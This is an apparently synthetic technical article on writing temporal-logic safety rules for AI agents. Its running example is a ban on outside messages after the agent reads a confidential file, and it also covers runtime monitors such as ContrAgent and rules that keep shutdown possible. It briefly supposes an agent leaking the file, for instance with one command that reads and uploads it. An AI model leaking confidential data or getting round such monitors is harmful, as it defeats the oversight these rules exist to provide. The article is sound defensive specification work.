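# Specifying temporal safety constraints for AI agents in temporal logic

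## What does a temporal formula say about an agent's behaviour?

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for reasoning about how the truth of statements changes over time. The best-known member in computer science, linear temporal logic (LTL), treats time as a single sequence of steps, and each LTL formula is true or false of one such sequence. Engineers write LTL formulas to state what hardware or software must and must not do while it runs, then check by proof or observation whether the system satisfies them. Geatti and Montanari (2023), in *The Safety Fragment of Temporal Logics on Infinite Sequences*, call temporal logic the de facto standard language for this purpose in formal verification and artificial intelligence.

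Temporal logic began in philosophy, where the logician Arthur Prior introduced what he called tense logic in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999), his motives concerned determinism, divine foreknowledge and human freedom. Amir Pnueli brought the idea to computing in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). The theory of program correctness had mostly dealt with programs that start, compute something and stop, and Pnueli pointed out that this left out an important class. An operating system, for example, normally never halts. It is correct if it responds to every request, which is a claim about the order of events. Pnueli adapted an existing tense logic to state and prove such claims. According to the abstract of *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991), his version was based on the single notion "forever", and later logics added "next", "until"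 and "since".

Here, an AI agent is a language model with access to tools. It takes an action, such as opening a file, receives the result, and chooses another action, repeating this until the session ends. Pnueli's framework applies to any system with a set of states, a relation between each state and its possible successors, and an initial state. He remarked that this includes robots, engineering systems and even biological systems, as long as they evolve in discrete steps. An AI agent also fits, because it makes one tool call after another.

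### A rule that no check on single actions can state

Suppose an organisation forbids its agent from sending anything outside after it has read the confidential file. In the short session below, e stands for "the agent reads the confidential file" and b for "the agent sends a message outside".

| Step | What the agent does | True at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lists the files in a folder | neither e nor b |
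| 2 | emails a supplier to ask for a delivery date | b |
| 3 | opens the confidential file | e |
| 4 | saves a summary to the local disk | neither e nor b |
| 5 | emails the supplier the same question again | b |

The rule allows the email at step 2 and forbids the one at step 5. Yet the two emails may be identical, down to the last character. A filter that looks at one action at a time has to give both the same verdict, so it either blocks a harmless message at step 2 or lets the forbidden one through at step 5. Nor does it help to filter the reading, since the rule allows that as well. Each action is acceptable taken alone, and the violation lies in their order. (One could scan the emails for confidential text, but that enforces a different rule. This one forbids even an innocent question once the agent has seen the file.)

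A *run*, or trace, is the sequence of steps that an agent and its surroundings go through, each labelled with what is true at that step. The table shows one whole run. The statements e and b are *atomic propositions*, which are true or false at each step and which the logic does not break into simpler statements. The *history* at a step is the part of the run up to and including that step.

A *state* is what a model records about the present moment, and whoever builds the model decides how much that includes. If the model records only whether e and b are currently true, steps 2 and 5 are in the same state. But the rule depends on whether the history contains a read, and only the history at step 5 does.

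### The temporal operators

LTL has the ordinary connectives, such as "not" (¬), "and" and "if ... then", and adds temporal operators, which let a formula's truth at one step depend on other steps in the run. A formula is true or false at each step, and a run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step. In the table below, φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

| Operator | True at a step when | On the five-step run |
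|---|---|---|
| X φ, "next" | there is a next step and φ is true at it | X e is true at step 2, since the read comes at step 3 |
| F φ, "eventually" | φ is true at this step or at some later one | F e is true at step 1 |
| G φ, "always" | φ is true at this step and at every later one | G ¬e is true at step 4, since no read occurs at step 4 or 5 |
| φ W ψ, "weak until" | φ is true at every step from this one until a step where ψ is true, or φ is true at every step from this one on | ¬e W b is true at step 1, since no read comes before the email at step 2 |
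| O φ, "once" | φ is true at this step or at some earlier one | O e is true at step 5 |
| Y φ, "yesterday" | there is a previous step and φ is true at it | Y e is true at step 4 |

*A First-Order Logic Characterization of Safety and Co-Safety Languages* (Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues, 2023) gives these truth conditions, except the one for W. O and Y are past operators, and the rest are future operators. O e distinguishes the two emails, since it is false at step 2 and true at step 5. A formula for the rule can therefore check each message for an earlier read, or each read for a later message.

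"Always" here means "from this step on". If the agent reads the file only before step 4, G ¬e is false at step 1 but true at step 4. The formula covers the whole session only when it is evaluated at the start.

In LTL, F and G also cover the present step. In Prior's original reading they cover only later moments, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps that reading in its account of his logic. At step 3, where the agent opens the file, F e is true in LTL but false in Prior's logic, since the agent does not open the file again. Mixing the two conventions can easily shift a rule by one step.

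Plain "until", written U, is stricter than W. The formula φ U ψ requires ψ to become true at some point, whereas φ W ψ is also true if ψ never does and φ keeps holding. If the example session ends after step 1, when the agent has only listed some files, then ¬b W e ("no message until a read") is true of the session, but ¬b U e is false because the agent never reads the file. In *Proving Precedence Properties*, Manna and Pnueli base their treatment of precedence on such a weak until, which they call "unless".

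The readings above assume a run that ends, but runs in traditional LTL are infinite. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) represents a terminating program as an infinite run by repeating its final state forever. This is awkward when the labels record actions, because a session whose last step is sending an email would then send emails forever. Finite-trace LTL (LTLf) interprets the same operators over finite sequences. F then means "at some step before the session is over", and G covers the remaining steps. X needs more care. The last step has no next step, so X b and X ¬b are both false there, and a rule containing X can fail just because the session ended. Cimatti and colleagues also define a weak version of "next", which is automatically true at the last step. The two versions are equivalent over infinite runs.

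### Necessarily and possibly

People also state rules for agents in terms of what must or could happen. In modal logic, □ means "necessarily" and ◇ means "possibly". Their truth conditions use a *Kripke model*, which consists of a set of worlds, a relation that specifies which worlds are accessible from which, and a record of what is true at each world. □φ is true at a world when φ is true at every world accessible from it, and ◇φ is true when φ is true at one or more of them.

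In a model with three worlds, the agent is waiting for a task in the first, and only the other two are accessible from there. The agent reads the file in both of these worlds, but sends a message only in the second. At the first world, □e is true because the agent reads the file in both accessible worlds, while ◇b is true and □b is false because it sends a message in only one of them. If no world is accessible from the third, then □b is true there even though the agent sends nothing, because by definition □b is false only when there is an accessible world where the agent doesn't send a message.

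The modeller chooses what the worlds and the accessibility relation represent. In *The Modal Logic of Programs*, Manna and Pnueli (1979) took worlds to be program states and accessibility to be derivability between states during execution. The chapter *Temporal Logic* in the textbook *Logic 2: Modal Logic* observes that a model of time is a Kripke model with the worlds relabelled as times and accessibility as "earlier than", which makes G a box-like operator. But accessibility can also mean "could happen" or "is permissible", and □ then means something different from G.

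### Safety and liveness

The rule about the confidential file is what Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, called a safety property, which states that something will not happen. Other requirements are liveness properties, which state that something must happen, and the difference affects how one checks them. Lamport was generalising Robert Floyd's earlier work on sequential programs, which involved proving that a program never stops with a wrong result and that it does stop. Lamport later explained that he needed broader notions because few algorithms with several processes were supposed to terminate.

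Whether a rule is a safety property in this sense does not depend on how much harm breaking it would cause. For example, a rule that the agent never uses semicolons is a safety property.

Lamport's wording is informal, and Alpern and Schneider gave exact definitions. For them a property is a set of infinite runs, and a system has the property when every run it can produce belongs to the set. A property P is a safety property if and only if the following holds:

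If a run σ is not in P, then for some number i, every run that begins with the first i steps of σ is also not in P.

A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that makes the violation certain, whatever happens later. Geatti and Montanari call such a beginning a *bad prefix*.

The rule about the confidential file passes this test. If a run breaks the rule, the agent reads the file at some step and sends a message at a later step. Every continuation after that message also breaks the rule, because the read and the message remain in the record. In the example, the bad prefix is complete only at step 5, since after step 4 the agent could still have kept silent for the rest of the session. A monitor, a program that reads the run step by step, can therefore recognise the violation as soon as it occurs.

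The requirement "every request is eventually answered" is a liveness property, which Alpern and Schneider define as one where every finite beginning of a run has at least one continuation that satisfies the property. In this case, there is always a continuation in which the agent answers all outstanding requests and no more arrive. A run in which some request is never answered violates the requirement, but no finite beginning of that run makes the violation inevitable, so the requirement is not a safety property.

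Adding a deadline changes the classification. "Every request gets an answer within ten steps" is a safety property, because ten steps without an answer after a request make a bad prefix. The end of a session has a similar effect under LTLf. Even without a deadline, a session that ends with an unanswered request violates the requirement that every request gets an answer. Before the session ended, an observer could not have been sure of the violation as long as the agent could still answer.

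Safety and liveness properties also require different methods of proof. To prove a safety property, one looks for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves. Suppose that opening the confidential file sets a flag, and that the mail tool does not send while the flag is set and never clears it. The condition "no message has gone out since the flag was set" is true at the start, and no step can make it false. This proves the property for a session of any length, provided that the flag is reliably set and the agent has no other way to send. To prove a liveness property, one has to find a quantity that keeps decreasing and cannot decrease for ever, such as the number of requests ahead in the queue.

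Many requirements are neither safety properties nor liveness properties. For example, "The agent sends nothing outside until a manager approves", written with the strict U, combines the two. The safety part, which W expresses by itself, forbids sending a message before the approval. The liveness part requires that the approval come at some point, so if the manager never replies, the run violates the formula even though the agent has sent nothing. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property is the smallest one that contains P, and the liveness property consists of P together with every run outside that safety property. A short topological argument shows that the second is a liveness property.

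They also noted that a safety property cannot require that something eventually happens. An agent that does nothing complies with the rule about the confidential file.

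## How is "after this event, never that behaviour" written?

In LTL, the rule about the confidential file is G(e → G ¬b), where e means that the agent reads the file and b means that it sends a message outside. "Never that behaviour" is G ¬b, which means that the agent sends no message outside at the current step or any later one. The formula e → G ¬b imposes this ban only if the agent reads the file at the current step. A run satisfies a formula when the formula is true at the first step, so e → G ¬b alone would cover only a read at the first step. The agent may read the file at any point, so the outer G applies the condition at every step.

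In the five-step session above, e → G ¬b is true at steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 because the agent does not read the file at those steps, and a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. At step 3 the agent reads the file, and G ¬b is false because of the email at step 5. That one step makes the whole formula false. If the session had stopped after step 4, the formula would have been true despite the email at step 2.

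### Equivalent formulas

A run violates the formula exactly when e is true at some step i and b is true at some step j, with i ≤ j. Several other formulas with the same condition suit other purposes.

The rule G(e → G ¬b) can also be written as ¬F(e ∧ F b), where F(e ∧ F b) describes a violation and the leading ¬ rules it out. Two substitutions turn the first form into the second. The outer G becomes ¬F¬, because "always φ" means the same as "not eventually not φ". The negation of "if e, then never b" then becomes "e, and at some point b". Without its leading ¬, the formula can be used to search logs for violations, since it is true of exactly the sessions in which the agent broke the rule.

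The formula (¬e) W (e ∧ G ¬b) lets the agent send messages (b) until it first reads the file (e), and requires that it send nothing from then on. If the agent never reads the file, ¬e holds throughout, which satisfies W. Later reads change nothing because the ban is already in force. The ¬e on the left ties the ban to the *first* read. The formula F e → F(e ∧ G ¬b) looks similar, but it requires only that the agent send nothing after some read. It therefore holds in a session where the agent reads the file, sends a message, then reads the file again and sends nothing more.

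G(b → ¬O e) applies the check when the agent sends a message, not when it reads the file. A message is acceptable only if the agent has not read the file at that step or earlier. This version is the closest to how software would apply the rule, since a program deciding whether to let a message out can use only what has happened so far. Cimatti and colleagues restate a result that an LTL property is a safety property if and only if it can be written as G α, where α contains only past operators. So every safety rule that LTL can express has a backward-looking version, though not always such a short one.

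*Shielded FOND* (Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) uses such formulas in automated planning, where a program must find a strategy that reaches a goal even when actions can have several outcomes. The strategy must also keep a given past formula true after every step. The method relies on identities such as O e ≡ e ∨ Y O e. If e means that the agent reads the file, the agent has read it by now exactly when it reads it at this step or had read it by the previous one. A program therefore has to remember only one bit, whether a read has occurred so far, and update it at each step. Formulas with only past operators can express the same properties of finite runs as LTLf, but planning for goals written in them is easier in the worst case. It is complete for exponential time, compared with doubly exponential time for LTLf goals.

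### When the read and the message share a step

The English word "after" doesn't specify whether the ban covers the step at which the agent reads the file. G(e → G ¬b) covers that step because G includes the present step. The *strict form*, G(e → X G ¬b), starts the ban one step later, so e at step i and b at step j violate it only if i < j, instead of i ≤ j. On infinite runs, the two formulas can differ only if e and b are true at the same step.

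Whether e and b can both be true at the same step depends on what the log counts as a step. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that checks an agent's tool calls against LTLf formulas. In the paper's runs, each action of the agent is one position, and a tool call's result is recorded with the call, so X means "at the agent's next action". Even so, one action can make both e and b true. For example, a single shell command can read the file and upload it. The strict form allows this command, which is the most direct leak, because the upload does not come at a later step than the read.

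The wider ban also has a drawback, because it can reject harmless emails. Some agents make several tool calls at once, and a log may record the batch as one step. If the batch contains a read and an email, G(e → G ¬b) is false, even though the model wrote the email before it had seen the file. Logging the calls separately doesn't solve this, because one of them must then be listed first even though they were made together. For a secrecy rule, blocking an occasional harmless email seems the smaller mistake, which makes G(e → G ¬b) the better default.

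When b is e itself, only the strict form allows e to happen at all. Suppose that an agent may issue at most one refund in a session, and let e stand for "the agent issues a refund". G(e → G ¬e) requires any step with a refund to have no refund, which is impossible, so the formula is equivalent to G ¬e, "never". The strict form bans only further refunds, which is "at most once". *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with the same structure, from a ticket-booking process in DECLARE, a language for rules about business processes. The customer may pay for a registration at most once, and the formula is ¬F(pay ∧ X F pay), which means that the customer never pays and then pays again at a later step.

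### Four formulas that nearly work

Each formula below drops or moves one piece of G(e → G ¬b). In the runs, each letter is one step, c is a step where neither e nor b is true, and the session ends after the last letter. Wrong verdicts are in bold.

| Formula | e b | b e | e c b | c e b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(e → G ¬b), the rule itself | false | true | false | false |
| e → G ¬b | false | true | false | **true** |
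| G(e → ¬b) | **true** | true | **true** | **true** |
| G(e → X ¬b) | false | **false** | **true** | false |
| F e → G ¬b | false | **false** | false | false |

Without the outer G, the formula e → G ¬b applies only if the agent reads the file at the first step. It misses the violation in "c e b" and would miss nearly all violations in practice, since agents usually do something else first, such as listing a folder.

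G(e → ¬b) lacks the inner G, so it forbids the agent only from reading and sending at the same step. It therefore misses the violation in all three runs that contain one. This formula expresses the check on single actions from the previous section.

G(e → X ¬b) forbids b only at the step immediately after e. The trace "e c b" therefore satisfies it, for example when an agent saves a summary to disk (c) before emailing it (b).

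F e → G ¬b errs in the other direction. It catches every violation, but it also forbids the harmless run "b e", because it bans messages from the whole session if the agent reads the file at any point. A program enforcing it would have to refuse any read that follows a message, so in the five-step session the agent could not read the file at step 3 after sending the routine email to the supplier at step 2. The same formula is right for other rules. In the ticket-booking process, cancelling and receiving a ticket rule each other out, whichever happens first. In DECLARE, this constraint is named "not coexistence".

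"e b" is the run that most people would try first, and only one of the four gives the wrong verdict on it.

### Weak next

One wrong verdict in the table has a different cause. In "b e", the agent sends a message, reads the file and stops. G(e → X ¬b) is false here only because the ordinary X always fails at the last step. With the ordinary X, the strict form G(e → X G ¬b) is likewise false for every session that ends with a read. It enforces the intended rule but also accidentally requires every read to be followed by another step.

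The remedy is *weak next*, written Xw here. *Logic Column 11* explains Xw φ as "if there is a next state, then φ holds there". *Time to Reason* (2026) defines it with the ordinary next operator X, as X φ ∨ ¬X true, where ¬X true holds only at the last step. The strict form for sessions that end is therefore G(e → Xw G ¬b).

De Giacomo and colleagues note that weak next also equals ¬X¬φ. Xw G ¬b is therefore the same as ¬X F b, so one can write the strict rule with the ordinary operator alone, as G(e → ¬X F b). Their formula for paying at most once has this form, so it still works when the payment is the last step. This form is useful because some systems, including ContrAgent, list only the ordinary X in their grammar. On infinite runs ¬X and X¬ are interchangeable, so someone used to infinite runs can easily write X G ¬b instead of ¬X F b and bring the defect back.

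To turn a session into an infinite run, the added steps must be ones in which the agent does nothing. If the last step were repeated instead, a session whose only refund is its last step would break "at most one refund".

The defect's effect depends on how the formula is checked. Xiao and colleagues distinguish a permanent violation, which no continuation can repair, from a current one, which counts only if the session ends now. While the agent is running, ContrAgent blocks an action only for a permanent violation. Under the faulty strict form, a read causes only a current violation, and any next action other than a message repairs it, so an operator would not notice the defect. When the same system evaluated the finished logs, though, it would count every session that ended on a read as a failure. Xiao and colleagues prove that the two kinds of check agree for safety properties, but with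 the ordinary X the strict form is not a safety property, because the one-step run "e" violates it and "e c" does not.

A cruder program that evaluated the formula after every step as if the session were over would raise an alarm at each read and withdraw it one step later. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) describes a logic that avoids this by treating the steps seen so far as the beginning of a longer run. The verdict is "true" or "false" only if every continuation would give that answer, and is otherwise undetermined. For G(e → G ¬b), the verdict becomes "false" as soon as the agent breaks the rule, but it is never "true", because a clean beginning can always continue with a read and then a message. One can therefore confirm that the agent has kept the rule only when the session ends.

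The ordinary X is the right choice for duties. Xiao and colleagues use formulas such as G(trigger → X tool), which requires the agent to call a particular tool in its next action after some trigger. If the session ends before the call, the agent has not done its duty, so the formula should be false, whereas ending the session does not violate a prohibition.

The backward-looking version of the strict rule, G(b → ¬Y O e), needs no special operator. Y O e is false at the first step because no step comes before it, so the rule correctly allows the agent to send a message then.

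### Bans that a person can lift

A ban that lasts for the rest of the session is often stricter than an organisation wants. Let r stand for "a human releases the agent from the ban". Then G(e → (¬b W r)) forbids messages from the moment of each read until the next release. If no release comes, the ban lasts to the end of the session, because W does not require r to occur.

If the formula used U instead, every session in which the human declined would violate it. Some rules are meant to work this way. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the formula forbids the agent from issuing a refund before an approval and also requires that an approval occur.

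The message may occur at the same step as the release, because W requires ¬b only at the steps before the one where r is true. This matters in ContrAgent's runs, where a human's message to the agent has no position of its own. A release that arrives between two actions would first show at the next action, which may be the email that was held until the release. If the release has its own step in the log and the organisation wants the message to come strictly later, the formula is G(e → (¬b W (r ∧ ¬b))).

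The formula has other consequences that a rule in English might leave unstated. A release granted before the read does not count, since the ban starts at the read and only a release from then on can end it. A second read starts a new ban, which needs a new release. A release at the same step as a read cancels that read's ban before it has any effect. And between a release and the next read the agent may send any number of messages, on any subject. (A release that covers one file and not another needs a logic with variables for files.)

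Many approval schemes allow one message per approval. Expressing this requires a second formula alongside the first: G((b ∧ O e) → Xw (¬b W r)). After each message that coincides with or follows a read, the agent must send nothing more until a new release. The next operator has to be weak because a strong next would prevent a session from ever ending with an approved message.

The liftable ban also has a backward-looking version, which uses the past operator S ("since"). The formula φ S ψ is true at a step if ψ is true at that step or was true at an earlier one, and φ has been true at every step after ψ was true, up to and including the current one. A message violates the rule if the agent has read the file and no release has occurred at the same step as that read or since then, so the rule is G(b → ¬(¬r S (e ∧ ¬r))). A program can track this, too, with one bit that a read sets and a release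 clears.

### A catalogue of patterns

Engineers wrote rules of this form long before AI agents existed. In 1999 Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett published an updated catalogue of ready-made formulas in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, because they believed few practitioners could write correct ones unaided. Their first example requires that, between being called to a floor and opening its doors there, a lift arrive at that floor at most twice. Expressing this requirement in LTL takes five nested "until" operators.

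Each entry in the catalogue combines a pattern, which specifies what must or must not occur, with a scope, which specifies the part of the run where the pattern applies. The pattern for prohibitions is "absence". The table gives its formula for each of the five scopes, taken from *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* on the Specification Patterns website, with the letters changed to e, b and r. The last column shows the number of examples of each that Dwyer and colleagues found in a survey.

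| Scope of the ban on b | Formula | Examples in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| the whole run | G ¬b | 41 |
| before r | F r → (¬b U r) | 5 |
| after e | G(e → G ¬b) | 12 |
| between e and r | G((e ∧ ¬r ∧ F r) → (¬b U r)) | 18 |
| after e until r | G((e ∧ ¬r) → (¬b W r)) | 9 |

The rule about the confidential file is "absence after e", and its liftable version is "absence after e until r". (The extra ¬r in the last row changes nothing, because ¬b W r is already true wherever r is true.) The formula also appears in *patterns.pml*, an example file in Debian's package for the Spin model checker, which writes G as a pair of square brackets that is easy to confuse with the □ of modal logic.

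Dwyer and colleagues surveyed 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers and their own students' projects. They compared each one with the catalogue by hand, and 511 of them, or 92%, fitted a pattern. The most common was "response", where one event must always follow another, followed by "universality", where something holds throughout, and then "absence". These three made up 80% of the sample. About 80% of the specifications applied to the whole run, but more than half of the absences, 44 out of 85, had a narrower scope. Prohibitions in the sample therefore often started or stopped at some event.

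The 92% is somewhat generous because it counts several variants of the patterns, as well as some of the roughly ten specifications that were clearly wrong, where the intended meaning fitted a pattern. The group, with its collaborators and students, wrote 304 of the 555 specifications. This probably did not inflate the result, since more of the specifications that fitted no pattern came from the group than from outsiders. The sample comes from areas such as communication protocols, avionics and databases, so it is only indirect evidence about rules for AI agents. The survey also did not test whether people write better formulas when they use the patterns. Dwyer and colleagues acknowledge that this would take experiments with human subjects.

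The catalogue also defines whether a scope includes its endpoints. In LTL, a scope includes the step that opens it and excludes the step that closes it, so b may not occur in the same step as e but may occur in the same step as r. Nearly all the specifications with a narrower scope followed this convention, and only three did the reverse. In notations where each step is a single event, two events cannot coincide, and the scope excludes both endpoints. Specification Patterns also gives "absence after e" as a regular expression, which allows any events except e, optionally followed by one e and then any events except b. If b and e are the same event, this expression allows it once, whereas the LTL formula for the same pattern forbids it entirely.

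The scope "between e and r" is wrong for a ban that a human can lift, because its formula contains F r in the "if" part and so applies only when a release comes later. An agent that reads the file and sends a message without ever getting a release complies with the formula. If the human releases the agent after the message, the formula becomes false at that moment, and a program that blocks the first violating step would block the release.

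## Are "always" and "never" the same as "necessarily" and "impossible"?

On a single run, G and F behave like "necessarily" and "possibly". They are the □ and ◇ of a Kripke model whose worlds are the steps of the run, where each step can access itself and all later steps, so the general laws of □ and ◇ apply to them.

Diodorus Cronus, a Greek logician who died in the early third century BC, held that "necessarily" means "always" and "impossible" means "never". He defined the possible as what is or will be true, and the necessary as what is true and will never be false. His Master Argument was meant to show that three plausible assumptions cannot all be true: every truth about the past is necessary, nothing impossible follows from something possible, and some things are possible that neither are nor ever will be true. Diodorus rejected the third and kept the other two.

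Prior revived this definition in the 1950s and asked which modal logic it produces. He first proposed S4, the logic of models where accessibility is reflexive and transitive, as "now or later" is. But the steps of a run form a line. If the agent reads the file at some step and sends a message at some step, then one happens before the other or both happen at the same step. So F e ∧ F b implies F(e ∧ F b) ∨ F(b ∧ F e). The corresponding formula with ◇ is not a law of S4, because e and b may be true in two different worlds, neither of which is accessible from the other.

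The Diodorean definition erases a distinction that matters for safety rules, between what an agent never does and what it cannot do. Suppose an agent has a working email tool throughout a session but never uses it. By Diodorus's definition, sending a message was impossible from the first step, although nothing prevented it. To preserve the distinction, the accessibility relation must include steps outside the actual run.

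### When every world is accessible from every other

The modal logic S5 is a common choice for necessity in the broadest sense. In its simplest models every world has access to every world, so □φ means that φ is true everywhere, and ◇φ means that it is true somewhere. Replacing each G in the file rule with □ gives □(e → □¬b), which looks like a faithful translation. In S5, however, it reduces to ◇e → □¬b. The proof takes three lines:

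1. All worlds have access to the same worlds, so □¬b is either true at all of them or false at all of them.
2. If □¬b is true at all worlds, then □(e → □¬b) is true. If □¬b is false at all worlds, then □(e → □¬b) is true exactly when e is false at every world.
3. So □(e → □¬b) is true exactly when □¬b or ¬◇e is true, which is the condition for ◇e → □¬b.

(S5 also allows models that fall into separate groups of mutually accessible worlds. The same proof works within each group.)

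If reading the file is possible anywhere, the reduced formula forbids sending everywhere, even before the reading. Suppose the agent emails a supplier, then reads the file and stops. The rule allows this session. But if the session's steps are the worlds and each has access to all the others, □(e → □¬b) is false, because the earlier email is accessible from the read. On a single run, the formula has the same truth value as F e → G ¬b, one of the four near misses in the previous section. If the worlds come from many sessions, the result is worse, because reading the file in one session rules out email in all the others. An organisation could comply only by removing the agent's access to the file or its ability to send anything.

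S5 also has the law ◇φ → □◇φ, meaning that whatever is possible is necessarily possible. The matching formula for runs, F φ → G F φ, is not a law. In the five-step session from the first section, F e is true at step 1, before the read, and false at step 4, after it. Possibilities can disappear as time passes, which an accessibility relation that connects every world to every other cannot represent.

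### When accessibility means "reachable from here"

A better model for an agent is a graph whose points are states and whose arrows are possible steps. Several arrows leave a state when the next step depends on what the agent, its user or one of its tools does. State t is accessible from state s if a path of zero or more arrows leads from s to t. For this relation, the box is AG and the diamond is EF, where A means "on every path from here" and E means "on some path from here".

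These operators belong to computation tree logic (CTL), a branching-time logic in which each temporal operator must directly follow an A or an E. The larger logic CTL\* allows A or E in front of any LTL formula. "Necessarily" and "always" therefore have separate symbols, A and G.

Philosophers had already seen the need for two symbols. *Logic 2* describes two readings of "will" for a branching future, both named by Prior. On the Peircean reading, "the agent will send a message" is true only if the agent sends one in every possible future, a condition written AF b in CTL. On the Ockhamist reading, which has the same structure as CTL\*, the sentence is true or false only relative to a chosen future, and additional operators mean "in all futures" and "in some future".

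In CTL the file rule becomes AG(e → AG ¬b), which means that from any reachable state where the agent reads the file, it cannot reach a state where it sends a message. The LTL formula G(e → G ¬b) is about single runs, and a system satisfies it when every run does. The two formulas agree if the runs of the system are exactly the paths through the graph that start at the initial state. The easiest way to prove this is to compare how each formula can fail.

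1. Suppose that some run violates G(e → G ¬b). The agent then reads the file at some step i and sends a message at some step j, with i ≤ j. Let s be the state at step i. The rest of the run is a path from s to a state where b is true, so AG ¬b is false at s. Since e is true at s and s is reachable, AG(e → AG ¬b) is false at the initial state.
2. Suppose instead that AG(e → AG ¬b) is false at the initial state. Some path then leads from there to a state s where e is true and AG ¬b is false. So some path leads out of s to a state where b is true.
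3. *The joining step.* Follow the path into s, then the path out of s. By assumption, the result is a run. The agent reads the file at s and sends a message at that step or later, so this run violates G(e → G ¬b).

In the joining step, the path out of s may come from a session that began differently. The proof assumes that the agent can take this path however it reached s. This is false if the agent's choices depend on parts of its history that the state does not record.

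Lamport (1980), in *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"*, stated the idea behind this assumption, that what a program does next depends only on its current state, not on how it got there. His formal condition, however, required only that removing the first state of an execution leaves another execution. Emerson and Halpern (1986), in *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited*, pointed out that this is too weak. They added *fusion closure*, which makes the joining step a general condition. If two executions pass through the same state, then one execution up to that state, followed by the rest of the other, is also an execution.

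Lamport's own examples show the gap. One is a scheduler that never makes a process wait N steps in a row. Removing the first state of an execution cannot lengthen a wait, so the scheduler meets his condition. But if one path ends in the middle of a wait and another begins in the middle of one, joining them can produce a wait that is too long, unless the state records how long the process has already waited.

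Emerson and Halpern also discuss *limit closure*, which requires an infinite path to count as an execution if each of its finite beginnings is the beginning of some execution. A set of infinite executions consists of all the infinite paths through some graph exactly when it satisfies limit closure, fusion closure and Lamport's condition. The agreement proof joins paths only once, so it does not need limit closure. The two versions of the file rule therefore still agree if we exclude runs in which, for example, a process waits forever for its turn.

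Putting an A before each temporal operator changes the meaning of other formulas. F G ¬b means that the agent eventually stops sending messages for good. AF AG ¬b means that on every path, sending a message eventually becomes *impossible*. Suppose an agent can wait indefinitely, and at any time can send a single message and then shut down. Every run satisfies F G ¬b, because the agent sends at most one message. But if the agent waits forever, sending the message remains possible at every step, so AF AG ¬b is false. Lamport proved that no formula of his branching-time logic is equivalent to F G φ, and Emerson and Halpern proved the same for CTL on graphs of the kind described here.

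### Requirements that something remain possible

An organisation may also want shutdown to be possible whenever the agent reads the confidential file. If off stands for "the agent has shut down", the CTL formula is AG(e → EF off). The LTL formula that looks most like it, G(e → F off), requires the agent to actually shut down after every read.

Writing "not never" instead of "eventually" changes nothing in LTL, where ¬G¬off is equivalent to F off. Both are true of exactly the runs that contain a shutdown. In branching time the two expressions can differ, which explains the title of Lamport's paper *'Sometime' is Sometimes 'Not Never'*. "Not never" means that off is true at some point on at least one path, while "sometime", as he defines it for branching time, requires this on every path. They are equivalent in a deterministic system, where each state has only one future. In a later note on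 the paper, Lamport recalls how people confused two uses of "not always". "It doesn't always rain" means that the rain eventually stops, whereas "the program doesn't always produce the right answer" means that it might produce a wrong one.

No other LTL formula expresses the requirement either, as one can prove by deleting runs. In one three-state system, the agent starts by reading the file and then works. From the working state, it can either keep working or shut down for good. AG(e → EF off) is true of this system.

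If some LTL formula ψ expressed the same requirement, all runs of a system would satisfy ψ exactly when AG(e → EF off) is true of the system. All runs of the three-state system would then satisfy ψ. Removing the arrow from working to shutdown leaves only the run where the agent reads the file and works for ever. This was already a run of the original system, so it would satisfy ψ, and AG(e → EF off) would have to be true of the reduced system. But it is false there, because the agent can no longer shut down. Hence no LTL formula expresses this requirement.

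The argument works because a system satisfies an LTL formula when all its runs do, so it still satisfies the formula after some runs are removed. Lamport used this argument in 1980, but with sets of executions that were not fusion closed. Emerson and Halpern repeated it with a two-state graph, which shows that the result does not depend on the lack of fusion closure. Tripakis (2019), in *Formal Specification*, gives "it is possible to recover from any fault" as another requirement that is not about single runs.

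AG(e → EF off) requires only that a path to shutdown exist at the moment of the read. Suppose that in a second system the agent moves after the read into one of two working states, and that it can shut down from only one of them. The formula is true of this system because a path to shutdown exists at the read, but shutdown becomes impossible once the agent enters the other working state. AG(e → AG EF off) requires that shutdown *stay* possible after the read. It is false of this system and true of the original three-state one.

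The two systems nevertheless have the same runs, so no LTL formula distinguishes them. In both, the agent reads the file and works forever, or it works for a while and shuts down. *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)* (Farzan, 2020) gives a similar textbook example of two vending machines that take a coin and deliver soda or beer. After taking the coin, one machine can still deliver either drink, while the other blocks one of its two buttons as it takes the coin. The customer sees the same sequences of payments and drinks from both.

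For the same reason, if nobody tried to shut the agent down, one cannot tell from the log whether shutdown was possible, because the log would be the same either way. One can get around this by introducing an atomic proposition k for "the shutdown switch works" and writing G(e → G k). That is an ordinary LTL safety property, but it takes the value of k as given, so someone must determine at each step whether k is true, for example by testing the switch.

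The deletion argument also applies to programs that block an agent's actions, because blocking removes runs. If blocking does nothing else, the system still satisfies every LTL rule it satisfied before, but it may no longer satisfy a requirement like AG(e → EF off). Suppose the agent shuts down only after an outside service confirms the request, and it has to send the service a message to get the confirmation. A program that enforces the file rule then blocks the only route to shutdown after a read. Engineers should therefore recheck such requirements whenever they add a restriction.

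### The dispute between linear and branching time

Lamport recommended branching time for nondeterministic algorithms, which succeed if any one of their possible computations succeeds. He recommended linear time for concurrent programs, which run several processes at once. A concurrent program has many possible paths, but only one of them actually happens. He acknowledged that the basic safety formula and the formula for "every request is eventually answered" mean the same in both logics. His case for linear time rested mainly on how people prove properties of programs.

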